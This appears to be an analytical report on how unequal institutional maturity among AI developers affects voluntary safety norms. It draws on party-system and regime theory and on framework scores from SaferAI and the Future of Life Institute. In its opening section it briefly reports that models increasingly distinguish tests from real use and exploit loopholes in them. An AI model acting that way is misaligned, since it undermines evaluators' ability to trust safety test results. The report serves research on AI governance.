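# The stability of AI safety norms when developers differ in institutional maturity

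## The norms, the developers and what stability means

The companies that build the most capable AI models share a small set of safety norms, which are expectations about how developers should behave whether or not a law backs them. Before a company releases a model, it should test whether the model could help someone do serious harm. It should publish a policy on how it will limit such harm, and keep to that policy. It should also report serious incidents. Most of what developers do under these norms remains voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal duties.

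AI developers differ widely in how far they have institutionalised safety norms. Institutionalisation is the process by which a practice becomes routine, staffed, valued for itself and able to survive a change of leaders or incentives. Some developers employ people whose whole job is to test models, give a committee authority over releases, and keep records of failures. Others have only a few pages on a website, or nothing.

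### Three norms

Evaluation before release means trying to find out what a model could do in the hands of its most dangerous users, while the developer can still withhold it. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of advanced models, describes an example in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, by running "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task. It also measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on an open biology benchmark.

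Results of this kind can change how a company releases a model. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a demanding standard, since the companies acted without proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues also warn that testing has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it once was.

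A safety framework connects such tests to decisions. It is a developer's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models, and it usually consists mainly of if-then rules. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR examined in December 2025 had two levels. A model reached "High" in biology if it gave novices real help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reached "Critical" if its capabilities opened up new kinds of severe harm, and OpenAI then required safeguards even during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

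Incident reporting is less clearly defined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of six large developers, defines it narrowly as formally notifying a designated government authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The Forum distinguishes this from information sharing, the continuing exchange of findings among developers and others, and from incident response, the work of containing the damage. Common usage also includes public accounts, such as Anthropic's November 2025 report on what it described as the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, in which attackers misused its Claude model. Outsiders sometimes investigate incidents too. METR's *Featured Research* includes an independent study, dated 26 August 2026, of how AI agents behaved and collaborated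 in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. Two months later, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. At that stage, only a handful of companies had adopted the norms.

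They became industry-wide at the next summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted. Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on 21 May 2024. The signatories included large American firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and firms from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* noted at the time.

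AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout each model's life, including before deployment, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. The strongest promise is in paragraph IV, where signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if required safeguards are not in place.

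In paragraph VI, the companies agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to meeting the commitments, so a signatory with an excellent framework but no staff to carry it out falls short. The preamble lets signatories change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. A company can therefore rewrite its framework without breaking the commitments, though nobody has defined how far such changes can go.

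The text barely covers incident reporting. Signatories agreed to "work toward information sharing" and to reward outsiders who find and report flaws, but accepted no duty to tell an authority when a serious incident occurs. The norm spread instead through a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and through reporting duties that legislators have since added.

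Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework. The division in the table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents.

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Safety framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
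| Related document only (2) | IBM (summary of its existing governance), Samsung (framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

A partial check from mid-2026 found no new frameworks from the firms it covered that had previously lacked one. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of experts grade nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index lists seven of the nine as signatories. Five of those seven had a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai still had none. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed.

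Counting twelve frameworks out of twenty is also generous, because the documents differ in what they contain. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. By METR's reading, only nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework lacks all three, although thresholds and a readiness to stop are central to the commitments the company signed in Seoul.

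### What makes a developer mature

A mature developer is one whose safety policy has named owners, resources, records and some check that can overrule commercial decisions. A nominal policy is a published safety policy with little staff, procedure or authority behind it. Outsiders cannot see into a company, but they can look for signs of maturity. These include a named person responsible for the risk, a body that can refuse a release and has done so, and internal and external audits of whether staff follow the policy. Other signs are staff who evaluate models, records of incidents, and a policy that has survived a change of leadership.

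Two invented developers, Aldgate and Brook, may make the signs easier to picture. Their published frameworks contain the same sentence, which forbids releasing a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon. Nine days before a launch, a tester at each company finds that the new model can guide a beginner past a step where earlier models failed.

At Aldgate the tester logs the result and sends it to the head of risk, a role named in the framework. She takes it to a release committee, most of whose members do not report to anyone in the product division. The committee delays the launch until new filters pass the same test. Some months later an internal auditor checks whether the committee followed its own procedure, and an outside firm repeats the experiment. When the chief executive leaves the following year, her successor inherits a committee with a budget, a calendar and a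 staff who expect it to meet, so people would notice if he abolished it.

At Brook the tester is an engineer on loan from the product team for a week. The framework does not specify who should receive a bad result, so he mentions it to his manager, who will lose a bonus if the launch is delayed. The manager judges the finding to be ambiguous. Brook releases the model on time and nobody writes anything down. No one at Brook has decided to break the policy, because no one there has the task of applying it. Both frameworks contain the same promise on biological weapons.

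Real developers lie between the two, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are among the best-resourced in the world. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It is therefore uncertain whether either company has the most important sign of maturity, a body that can say no to its leaders.

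Preparation has practical as well as symbolic value. The Frontier Model Forum judges that organisations that have written response plans, tested their escalation procedures and met the relevant outsiders in advance are better placed to handle an incident than those that build these capacities under pressure. Experience elsewhere makes this plausible, but the Forum gives no comparative figures for AI companies, and its members are the firms that have these capacities.

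The signs are limited as evidence. Companies decide what to disclose, and the institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice or verify what companies report about themselves. Anthropic's description of its own framework as substantially implemented, for example, comes from a survey response, not an audit. A policy's survival through a change of leadership is harder to fake, but nobody can observe it until the leaders change, which may be too late to be useful.

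### Three senses of stability

Here, a norm is stable to the extent that its wording, its strictness and developers' adherence to it last after someone breaks it or conditions change. A norm can keep some of these and lose others.

A norm's wording lasts if developers keep affirming the norm and publishing the documents that go with it. The framework norm looks stable by this measure. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. None of these companies has abandoned the idea of a framework.

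Strictness is how much a framework's wording requires: where the thresholds lie, how firmly a breach leads to action, and who may grant an exception. A framework can become less strict even as it gets longer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, but all four still publish a framework.

There were early signs that developers' conduct might not match their commitments. Before the Seoul summit, three of the four companies that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The agreement was then less than six months old, and the delay may have had technical or legal causes.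 However, expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) later stressed a persistent gap between published governance frameworks and actual safety practice across the industry. Students of organisations call such a gap between formal policy and practice decoupling.

A norm can therefore last in wording but fail in both strictness and conduct. A fall in strictness can also hide a failure of conduct. Suppose a company promises to pause at a certain threshold, deletes the promise, and then releases a model beyond the threshold. The release complies with the company's current policy, so anyone who checks conduct only against the latest version will find no violation. The fair comparison is with what the company had promised before it came under pressure.

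Often no comparison is possible. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict a company's decisions or to determine whether it has kept its word. They allow that low scores may be natural in so young a field, but even a firmly worded commitment is not strict if nobody can tell when a company breaks it.

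A developer's safety practices can also be ahead of its published commitments. Z.ai has published no framework, yet the Future of Life Institute credits it with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents. Counting documents would miss this, just as it would make Aldgate and Brook look equal.

The question is whether and how inequality between developers makes the norms fail in any of these senses. One reason to expect that it does is that a developer that pays for tests and accepts delays may fall behind a rival that does neither. Another is that a promise loses value once companies that ignore it can sign it too. But strong developers can also influence weak ones, if a weak developer copies a framework, hires people who know how to use it, and ends up with something close to Aldgate's committee. The pause pledges are a reason not to blame the weak members too quickly. The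 four companies that loosened them hold the top four places in the institute's ranking, so either pressure from less careful rivals affected them despite their institutions, or something other than inequality was the cause.

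## What political science says about regimes with unequal members

Political scientists have long asked whether a system can be stable when some of its members are well-established organisations and others barely exist. Much of this work concerns political parties, and a separate literature covers states, which share rules without a government above them. Both distinguish the strength of individual members from the stability of the relations among them, but discussions of AI safety often treat them as the same thing.

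### Strong members and stable systems

The idea of institutionalisation owes most to the political scientist Samuel Huntington. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) he defined it as the process by which organisations and procedures "acquire value and stability", and he proposed four criteria for it. An adaptable organisation survives new tasks and the departure of its first leaders. A complex one has many sub-units. An autonomous one is independent of other social groups and their ways of behaving. Members of a coherent one agree on its purpose and on how to settle disputes.

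Aldgate, the invented developer with a working release committee, does well on all four criteria, but they can conflict. *Party Institutionalization in New Democracies* (Randall and Svåsand, 2002) cites another scholar's view that no organisation could plausibly have all four to the maximum. For example, a developer might build an elaborate procedure around biological threats and then be unable to adapt it when hacking becomes the more urgent risk.

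Randall and Svåsand prefer a different set of four elements. A party has "systemness" if its members deal with one another often and in regular ways. It has "value infusion" if supporters are committed to it beyond what they personally gain. The third element is freedom to decide its own policies, and the fourth is that outsiders take the party's existence for granted and plan around it. A party can have some of these without the others. Argentina's Peronist party inspired great loyalty, but its members evaded, manipulated and fought over its rules. An AI company could similarly have staff who care about safety but leaders who bypass safety procedures.

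In the same article, Randall and Svåsand observe that scholars who thought strong parties were good for democracy had tacitly assumed that parties would be institutionalised fairly evenly. In new democracies they often were not. A party with close ties to the old authoritarian rulers, or one that had won the first election and enjoyed the advantages of office, could stunt the growth of the others. Even in Botswana, which scholars usually count among Africa's most democratic states, the government's airline and railways carried government newspapers free of charge but did not offer independent papers the same service.

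On this account, extreme unevenness makes a party system less competitive and is likely to leave whole sections of society without meaningful representation. The system then adapts poorly, people lose trust in parties, and the system may not last. Randall and Svåsand make this argument conceptually, with illustrations, and do not measure the effect.

In the party case, the strong members do the damage because they hold resources that the others need, whereas the usual worry about AI norms is that a careless developer will undercut a careful one. Something similar to the party case would happen if a few rich AI companies hired most of the people who know how to test a model for biological risk. Their own safety work would improve, and the industry average might rise, but weaker developers would find it harder to catch up.

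Weak members may not mature with time. Some norms do spread quickly once enough actors have adopted them, which scholars call a norm cascade. But Mainwaring (1998), in *Rethinking Party Systems Theory in the Third Wave of Democratization*, finds no necessary progression from weak to strong institutions. He takes institutionalisation in politics to mean that actors have clear and stable expectations about how others will behave. These expectations can break down, as they did in Italy, Canada, Peru and Venezuela in the 1990s, even though Italy and Canada had had well-established party systems until then.

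### Which comes first

Even if strong parties and a stable party system are different things, one may produce the other. *Party and Party System Institutionalization* (2023), by Casal Bértoa, Enyedi and Mölder, examines which appears first. Its data cover 60 historical party systems in 45 European countries since 1848, with 729 elections and 878 parties.

They measured the parties and the party system separately. The score for parties combined their average age with an index of how far voters stayed with parties that had competed since the system began. A party system scored high if governing parties tended to leave office together, coalitions repeated familiar combinations, and new parties rarely entered government. The two scores were moderately correlated (0.42), and about a quarter of the systems were relatively strong on one and weak on the other. The French Third Republic, for instance,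 had well-established parties, but only 15 of its 61 governments had a familiar combination of them.

To find whether parties or party systems institutionalise first, Casal Bértoa and colleagues used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help to predict later values of another. Only 36 of the systems had long enough records. In these, the institutionalisation of parties helped to predict the later institutionalisation of the system (p < 0.001), but the institutionalisation of the system did not significantly predict that of the parties (p = 0.17). In Italy, for example, the seven main parties were established well before a regular pattern of coalitions formed in the early 1960s, and the system collapsed after six of the seven dissolved in the mid-1990s. The order was reversed only in Andorra, Denmark and North Macedonia.

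This result suggests building up the members first, but it has limits. A Granger test establishes that one change came before another, which is necessary for a causal claim but does not prove one. The pattern also weakened when the researchers used other measures. With three party indicators from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that rates political institutions, they found only one significant result.

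In *Political Parties or Party Systems?*, Casal Bértoa used data on European democracies from 1848 to 2014 to look for conditions necessary or sufficient for democracy to survive. He concluded that the institutionalisation of the party system as a whole had favoured survival, but that of individual parties had not. He also found that democracies did not collapse once their party systems had passed a certain threshold of institutionalisation. Together, the two studies suggest that strong members help to create stable relations, and that survival then depends on those relations.

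Researchers usually measure a party system by averaging the features of its parties, but Casal Bértoa and colleagues object that an average leaves out the interactions that make it a system. Judging AI safety norms by counting published safety frameworks has the same defect, because the count covers each company separately. A measure of the system would cover interactions between companies, such as whether they regularly exchange findings and how they react when one of them breaks a promise.

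### Rules that last and rules that bind

Levitsky and Murillo, who study politics in Latin America, divide the strength of an institution into enforcement and durability, and argue that institutions vary widely on both. In *Lessons from Latin America*, they argue that limited enforcement is often a source of durability. One reason is that people whom a rule would hurt have little cause to fight for its repeal if the authorities don't enforce it against them. Whole states can decouple rules from practice in this way. In the 1990s, Latin American governments that wanted more flexible labour markets kept their labour laws but enforced them less, as Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo recount in *The Political Origins of Institutional Weakness*.

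The framework norm may have lasted partly for the same reason. Publishing a policy takes very little from a nominal member, so it has no reason to attack the norm. A pause commitment could force a mature developer to give up a launch, and leading developers have weakened or dropped that commitment.

Brinks and colleagues also propose measuring a rule's strength as the difference between the outcome under the rule and the outcome that would have occurred without it. They define the rule's ambition as the distance between its stated goal and the outcome without it.

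Suppose that developers would test 20 per cent of their new models if no rule existed. A modest rule requires 25 per cent, and developers comply fully, but its strength, meaning the increase in testing it causes, is only 5 percentage points. An ambitious rule requires 90 per cent, and developers test 60. Its strength is 40 points, although that is only 57 per cent of the increase needed to reach its goal. Comparing the rules by compliance alone would favour the modest one, even though it increases testing by less.

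The weak point of this method is the 20 per cent figure, since nobody can observe what developers would have done without the rule. Brinks and colleagues note that low compliance can make the public cynical and undermine a rule's legitimacy, even when the rule achieves a good deal. The ambitious rule in the example might therefore do more good each year but last fewer years.

Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019), in *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, distinguish three forms of weakness. A rule is insignificant if people comply with it but would have behaved the same way without it. Noncompliance occurs when the authorities choose not to enforce a rule or fail to win cooperation. Instability means the rules change unusually often. AI safety norms could suffer from any of these. For example, Anthropic's repeated revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy might count as instability, though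 one would also expect frequent revision in a young science.

### Cooperation without a government

States often follow shared rules even though no authority can force them to. Krasner (1982), in *Structural causes and regime consequences*, calls such an arrangement a regime and defines it as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in a given area. Unlike a temporary bargain, a regime does not shift with every change in power or interests.

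By this definition the Seoul commitments are at most a partial regime, because they contain norms and some rules but no joint procedure for deciding whether a signatory has broken them. Even shared expectations do not guarantee obedience. The rules of sovereignty, for example, are widely understood but frequently violated, as Krasner (2001) argues in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*.

According to hegemonic stability theory, cooperation between states depends on a hegemon, a state powerful enough to provide the common good itself or make others contribute. A large actor has more reason to contribute because it receives more of the benefit. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, accepts this point but considers the theory incomplete, because it explains who would supply a regime and neglects why other states would want one.

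*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) uses simple formal models to show that the decline of a dominant power can leave states collectively better off and distribute the gains more fairly. Hegemonic stability theory had assumed that several states could not act together. If they can, a small group may replace the hegemon, provided that its members all gain from cooperating even when no other state joins.

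In a hypothetical group of ten developers, each one that follows a norm loses 3 units and gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. A developer that follows the norm alone ends up 2 units worse off. If four follow it, each gains 4 and loses 3, so each ends up 1 unit better off, while the other six gain 4 and lose nothing.

Each of the four would gain more by free riding if the other three kept following the norm. But with only three members, each would gain 3 from the norm and lose 3 by following it, so they would have no reason to continue. A member that expects its departure to end the arrangement will therefore stay, because staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth nothing. The norm can last among four of the ten developers, which is relevant to whether a scheme needs to admit weak members.

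Competition makes this harder. If each outsider also takes business worth half a unit from every member, four members lose 2 units each, and the smallest group that benefits its members has six. For AI, it therefore matters how much careful developers lose to careless ones, as well as how many careful ones there are.

Secrecy is a further difficulty. Gowa (1989) argued in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that critics of hegemonic theory had paid too little attention to strategic interdependence and unequal information. In the example, a member that leaves in secret receives 3 units and gives up nothing, as long as the others believe it still follows the norm. AI developers face a serious temptation to do this because outsiders can rarely see whether a company has run a test properly.

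Gowa's title refers to another issue in that debate, whether states can exclude others from the benefits of cooperation. AI developers can do so for some goods. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, can keep shared findings about vulnerabilities among themselves, which gives other companies a reason to join. But members cannot limit protection from an engineered pandemic to themselves.

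### Unable or unwilling

The right response to a broken rule depends on why the member broke it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep their treaties. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, and the time that large changes take. They therefore favoured clearer rules, more openness about conduct and help for weak members, and doubted that punishment would achieve much.

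Brook, the invented developer with a policy and nobody to apply it, partly fits this account. Clearer wording and a permanent evaluator would have helped, but neither would have changed the manager's financial interest in launching on time.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to this optimistic view in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that compliance is often high because states sign agreements that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. They called the distance from that baseline an agreement's depth, which is close to what Brinks and colleagues later called ambition. Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. If this is right, a record of compliance with undemanding rules is no evidence that demanding ones would survive without penalties.

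The top-ranked developers that weakened their pause commitments probably did not lack staff or skill, so their retreat fits the reply to the capacity account better than the account itself. They loosened the most demanding commitment and kept the less demanding ones. Unclear rules may have contributed, and a company may also sincerely change its mind about which safeguards work.

The evidence is less informative for weak developers. A company without a framework may lack people who could write and apply one, or it may see no advantage in having one. Offering help would be one way to find out which. If a developer received free testing and ignored the results, lack of capacity could not be the whole explanation.

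Brinks and colleagues describe a case in which enforcement clearly failed for lack of will. By the 1820s every southern US state had a law against duelling, yet prosecutors rarely charged duellists, and judges and juries were unwilling to convict them. The men responsible for enforcement belonged to the society that regarded duels as affairs of honour. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it filled its release committee with product managers, however well it trained them.

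The arguments that follow a breach can affect a norm as much as the breach itself. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2020) separates disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. People who argue about application usually accept the norm, and their argument can make it clearer and stronger, while widespread disputes about validity are more likely to weaken it.

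A developer that claims its model falls below the biology threshold is disputing how the rule applies, but one that claims no company should pause while its rivals continue is challenging the pause commitment itself, even if it still supports testing. This suggests that a mature developer's public argument against a commitment could do more damage than a weak developer's quiet failure to keep it, because other companies can adopt the argument.

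### Which norms inequality harms

Whether inequality matters also depends on how the members' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In the best-shot case only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. In the summation case all contributions add up. In the weakest-link case only the smallest contribution counts. Hirshleifer's example is a low island where each citizen builds a section of the sea wall, and the lowest section determines whether the island floods.

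The table uses an example of five developers with protection levels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, where 1 means perfect protection. It shows the result in each case, first at these levels and then at changed levels, using the mean for summation.

| Protection levels | Best shot (highest) | Summation (mean) | Weakest link (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.1 |
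| Strongest developer improves to 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Weakest developer improves to 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| All five developers at 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The last row has the same mean as the first but no inequality. Equality lowers the best-shot result from 0.9 to 0.58 and raises the weakest-link result from 0.1 to 0.58. Inequality therefore helps when the result depends on the strongest member and hurts when it depends on the weakest.

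Sharing evaluation methods resembles the best-shot case. If one developer invents a good test for biological risk and publishes it, the others can use it even if they couldn't have invented it. A field with one excellent laboratory may therefore do better than a field with five mediocre ones. Running the test doesn't fit the best-shot case, because a company without evaluators gains little from a published method.

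Pooling lessons from incidents is closer to summation, because each report adds to what developers know. A company that reports nothing withholds its own lessons but doesn't make other companies' reports less useful. The comparison to a sum is only approximate, since the tenth report of the same fault adds less than the first.

Preventing misuse comes closest to the weakest-link case, because someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model. Even the lowest figure, 0.1, may be too optimistic. If each level is the chance that a developer stops one attempt at misuse, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all five developers stop an attacker who tries each of them once is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 2 per cent.

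This calculation assumes that all five models are capable enough to help the attacker. If the two least protected developers' models could not help a novice make a weapon, the lowest protection level that matters is 0.7. A developer with weak safety institutions poses little risk of this kind while its models are far less capable than the others, but the risk grows as they catch up.

Hirshleifer also found that voluntary contributions fall short less severely in the weakest-link case than in the others. A citizen who neglects his part of the sea wall floods his own house, so he has a reason to keep up with his neighbours. This incentive is weaker among AI developers, because most of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the company. As the table shows, raising the strongest developer's protection from 0.9 to 1.0 does not reduce the risk of misuse, but helping the weakest developer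 improve would. The strongest developer therefore has a selfish reason to share staff and tools with the weakest, unless it fears strengthening a competitor.

### From parties and states to companies

No published work appears to apply party-system theory to AI developers, so the comparison is an inference, and it is weak in several places. Parties compete under a state that runs elections and usually supports them in other ways. Randall and Svåsand regard public subsidies, media access and legal protection as signs of an institutionalised party system. AI safety norms are still mostly voluntary, and no electorate regularly removes developers that neglect them.

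There is also far less evidence about AI developers than about European parties. Research on the parties can draw on more than 150 years of elections, while AI developers have had safety frameworks only since 2023. There is only one small group of leading developers, and no other to compare it with. Nobody can yet test whether strong companies come before a stable set of norms, as strong parties seem to come before a stable party system.

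Failure also has different consequences for parties and AI developers. A party that collapses mostly hurts its own supporters, and a party system can tolerate a few short-lived parties at its edges. But a single AI model that helped someone spread a pathogen could harm people everywhere, including the customers and staff of the most careful developers. Party research gives little guidance here because it focuses mainly on parties that win votes and enter governments, whereas a small AI developer with few customers would matter as much as a large one if its model were dangerous enough.

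Regime theory is a closer match in some respects. It deals with a small number of actors that meet repeatedly, monitor one another imperfectly and have no joint enforcer. But companies can merge, go bankrupt or lose half their safety staff to a rival in a year, which makes their promises less durable than those of most states. Governments can also impose duties on companies, which no government can do to sovereign states, so the lack of an enforcer among AI developers is largely a choice that legislatures can reverse.

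## How unequal AI developers' safety institutions are

Some researchers compare AI developers by scoring what the companies have written, while others ask experts for grades or test the models. All three methods show large differences between developers, but they do not always identify the same developers as mature.

### What the frameworks promise

The most detailed measurement covers only documents. In a study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that signatories of the Seoul commitments had published. They excluded everything else the companies had written, reasoning that a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe a practice the company has since dropped.

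The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and fall into four groups of equal weight. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards and security, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who advises on them and who checks them.

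On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 per cent for not mentioning the subject to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company might do. One criterion is whether a company has described how much risk it will accept. xAI received 50 per cent because it named a figure for misuse, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but set no limit for the risk of losing control of a model. Google DeepMind received 10 per cent because it referred to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining what that meant.

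The last column of the table is the plain average of the three groups other than governance.

| Developer | Overall (%) | Governance (%) | Average of the other three groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 16 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 17 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 16 |
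| Nvidia | 16 | 23 | 13 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 18 | 20 | 16 |

Anthropic's score is about four times Cohere's, and two developers score well above the other ten. Even those two reach only about a third of the standard. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious standard, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low scores.

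A single score also doesn't show how much developers differ in their strengths and weaknesses. xAI does fairly well at describing threats (22 per cent for risk identification) but hardly describes its safeguards (5 per cent for risk treatment), while Microsoft scores 7 per cent for risk identification and 28 per cent for risk treatment.

The table understates the inequality because it omits developers without a framework. Stelling and colleagues list six Seoul signatories that have none. Counting each of them as zero would lower the median from 18 per cent to about 13.5 per cent.

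Some of the scores also describe documents that are no longer in force. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The company replaced it in February 2026 with version 3, which removed the promise to pause unilaterally, among other changes. The study scored xAI's framework from August 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The ranking is best read as describing the situation before February 2026.

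### Where the gap is widest

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the companies had on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80 and 20 per cent on two equally weighted criteria, averaging 50, and another scores 10 and 60, averaging 35. The peer ceiling is the average of the two best scores, 80 and 60, which is 70 per cent.

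If all the companies had identical frameworks, the ceiling, the best score and the median would be the same, so the gaps between them show how unevenly companies have adopted good provisions.

| Group of criteria | Median (%) | Best single developer (%) | Peer ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16 | 32 (OpenAI) | 47 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17 | 28 (OpenAI) | 39 |
| Risk treatment | 21 | 41 (Anthropic) | 54 |
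| Risk governance | 20 | 49 (Anthropic) | 75 |
| Overall | 18 | 34 (Anthropic) | 54 |

The gap is widest in governance, where strong provisions are spread across different companies. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, describes a full risk committee of managers and promises annual external audits. OpenAI has the best-documented advisory group, and its board has a safety committee to review decisions and can reverse them. Only Anthropic clearly describes an executive in charge of its framework. Nvidia promises regular safety drills, and Microsoft comes closest to describing an internal audit.

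Most of these provisions are rare. The median score is zero for a risk committee of managers, an executive risk officer and a central team that coordinates risk management, and seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit. By contrast, ten of the twelve score at least 50 per cent for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. Few frameworks describe anyone with the standing to object to that decision, such as the body that Aldgate had and Brook lacked in the earlier example.

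Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in governance is wide because companies could copy good governance from other industries but mostly have not. Banks and nuclear operators, for example, have long had risk committees and internal auditors. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best developers score poorly, perhaps because methods for estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe do not yet exist.

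If this is right, weak developers could close much of the governance gap using existing methods. However, Microsoft and Amazon, whose corporate governance departments are well established, score only 25 and 21 per cent. Either access to the methods is not enough, or these companies apply them to AI without saying so in their frameworks.

The ceiling may be somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also picks up any score that was too generous. A different researcher gave the first scores for governance, which could make that group look more advanced than the others, although that researcher was probably not lenient in general, since many of the governance scores are zero.

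### What a panel of experts concluded

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers more than frameworks. The institute gathered evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators, which range from bug bounties and benchmark results to whistleblowing policies and lawsuits. It sent the evidence to seven outside experts in AI and governance, who graded the developers in whichever of the six domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, using the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

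The institute mainly chose companies that lead in capability, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Only five of its nine developers also appear in the SaferAI study. The other four are the ones without a published framework.

| Developer | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework domain | Governance domain | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
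| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | C− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D− | D− | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | None | F | F | F | No |

OpenAI's score is just below 2.3, which corresponds to a C+. The index lists the company's grade as a C in its tables but as a C+ in one passage in the text. Anthropic and Mistral are more than two full grades apart.

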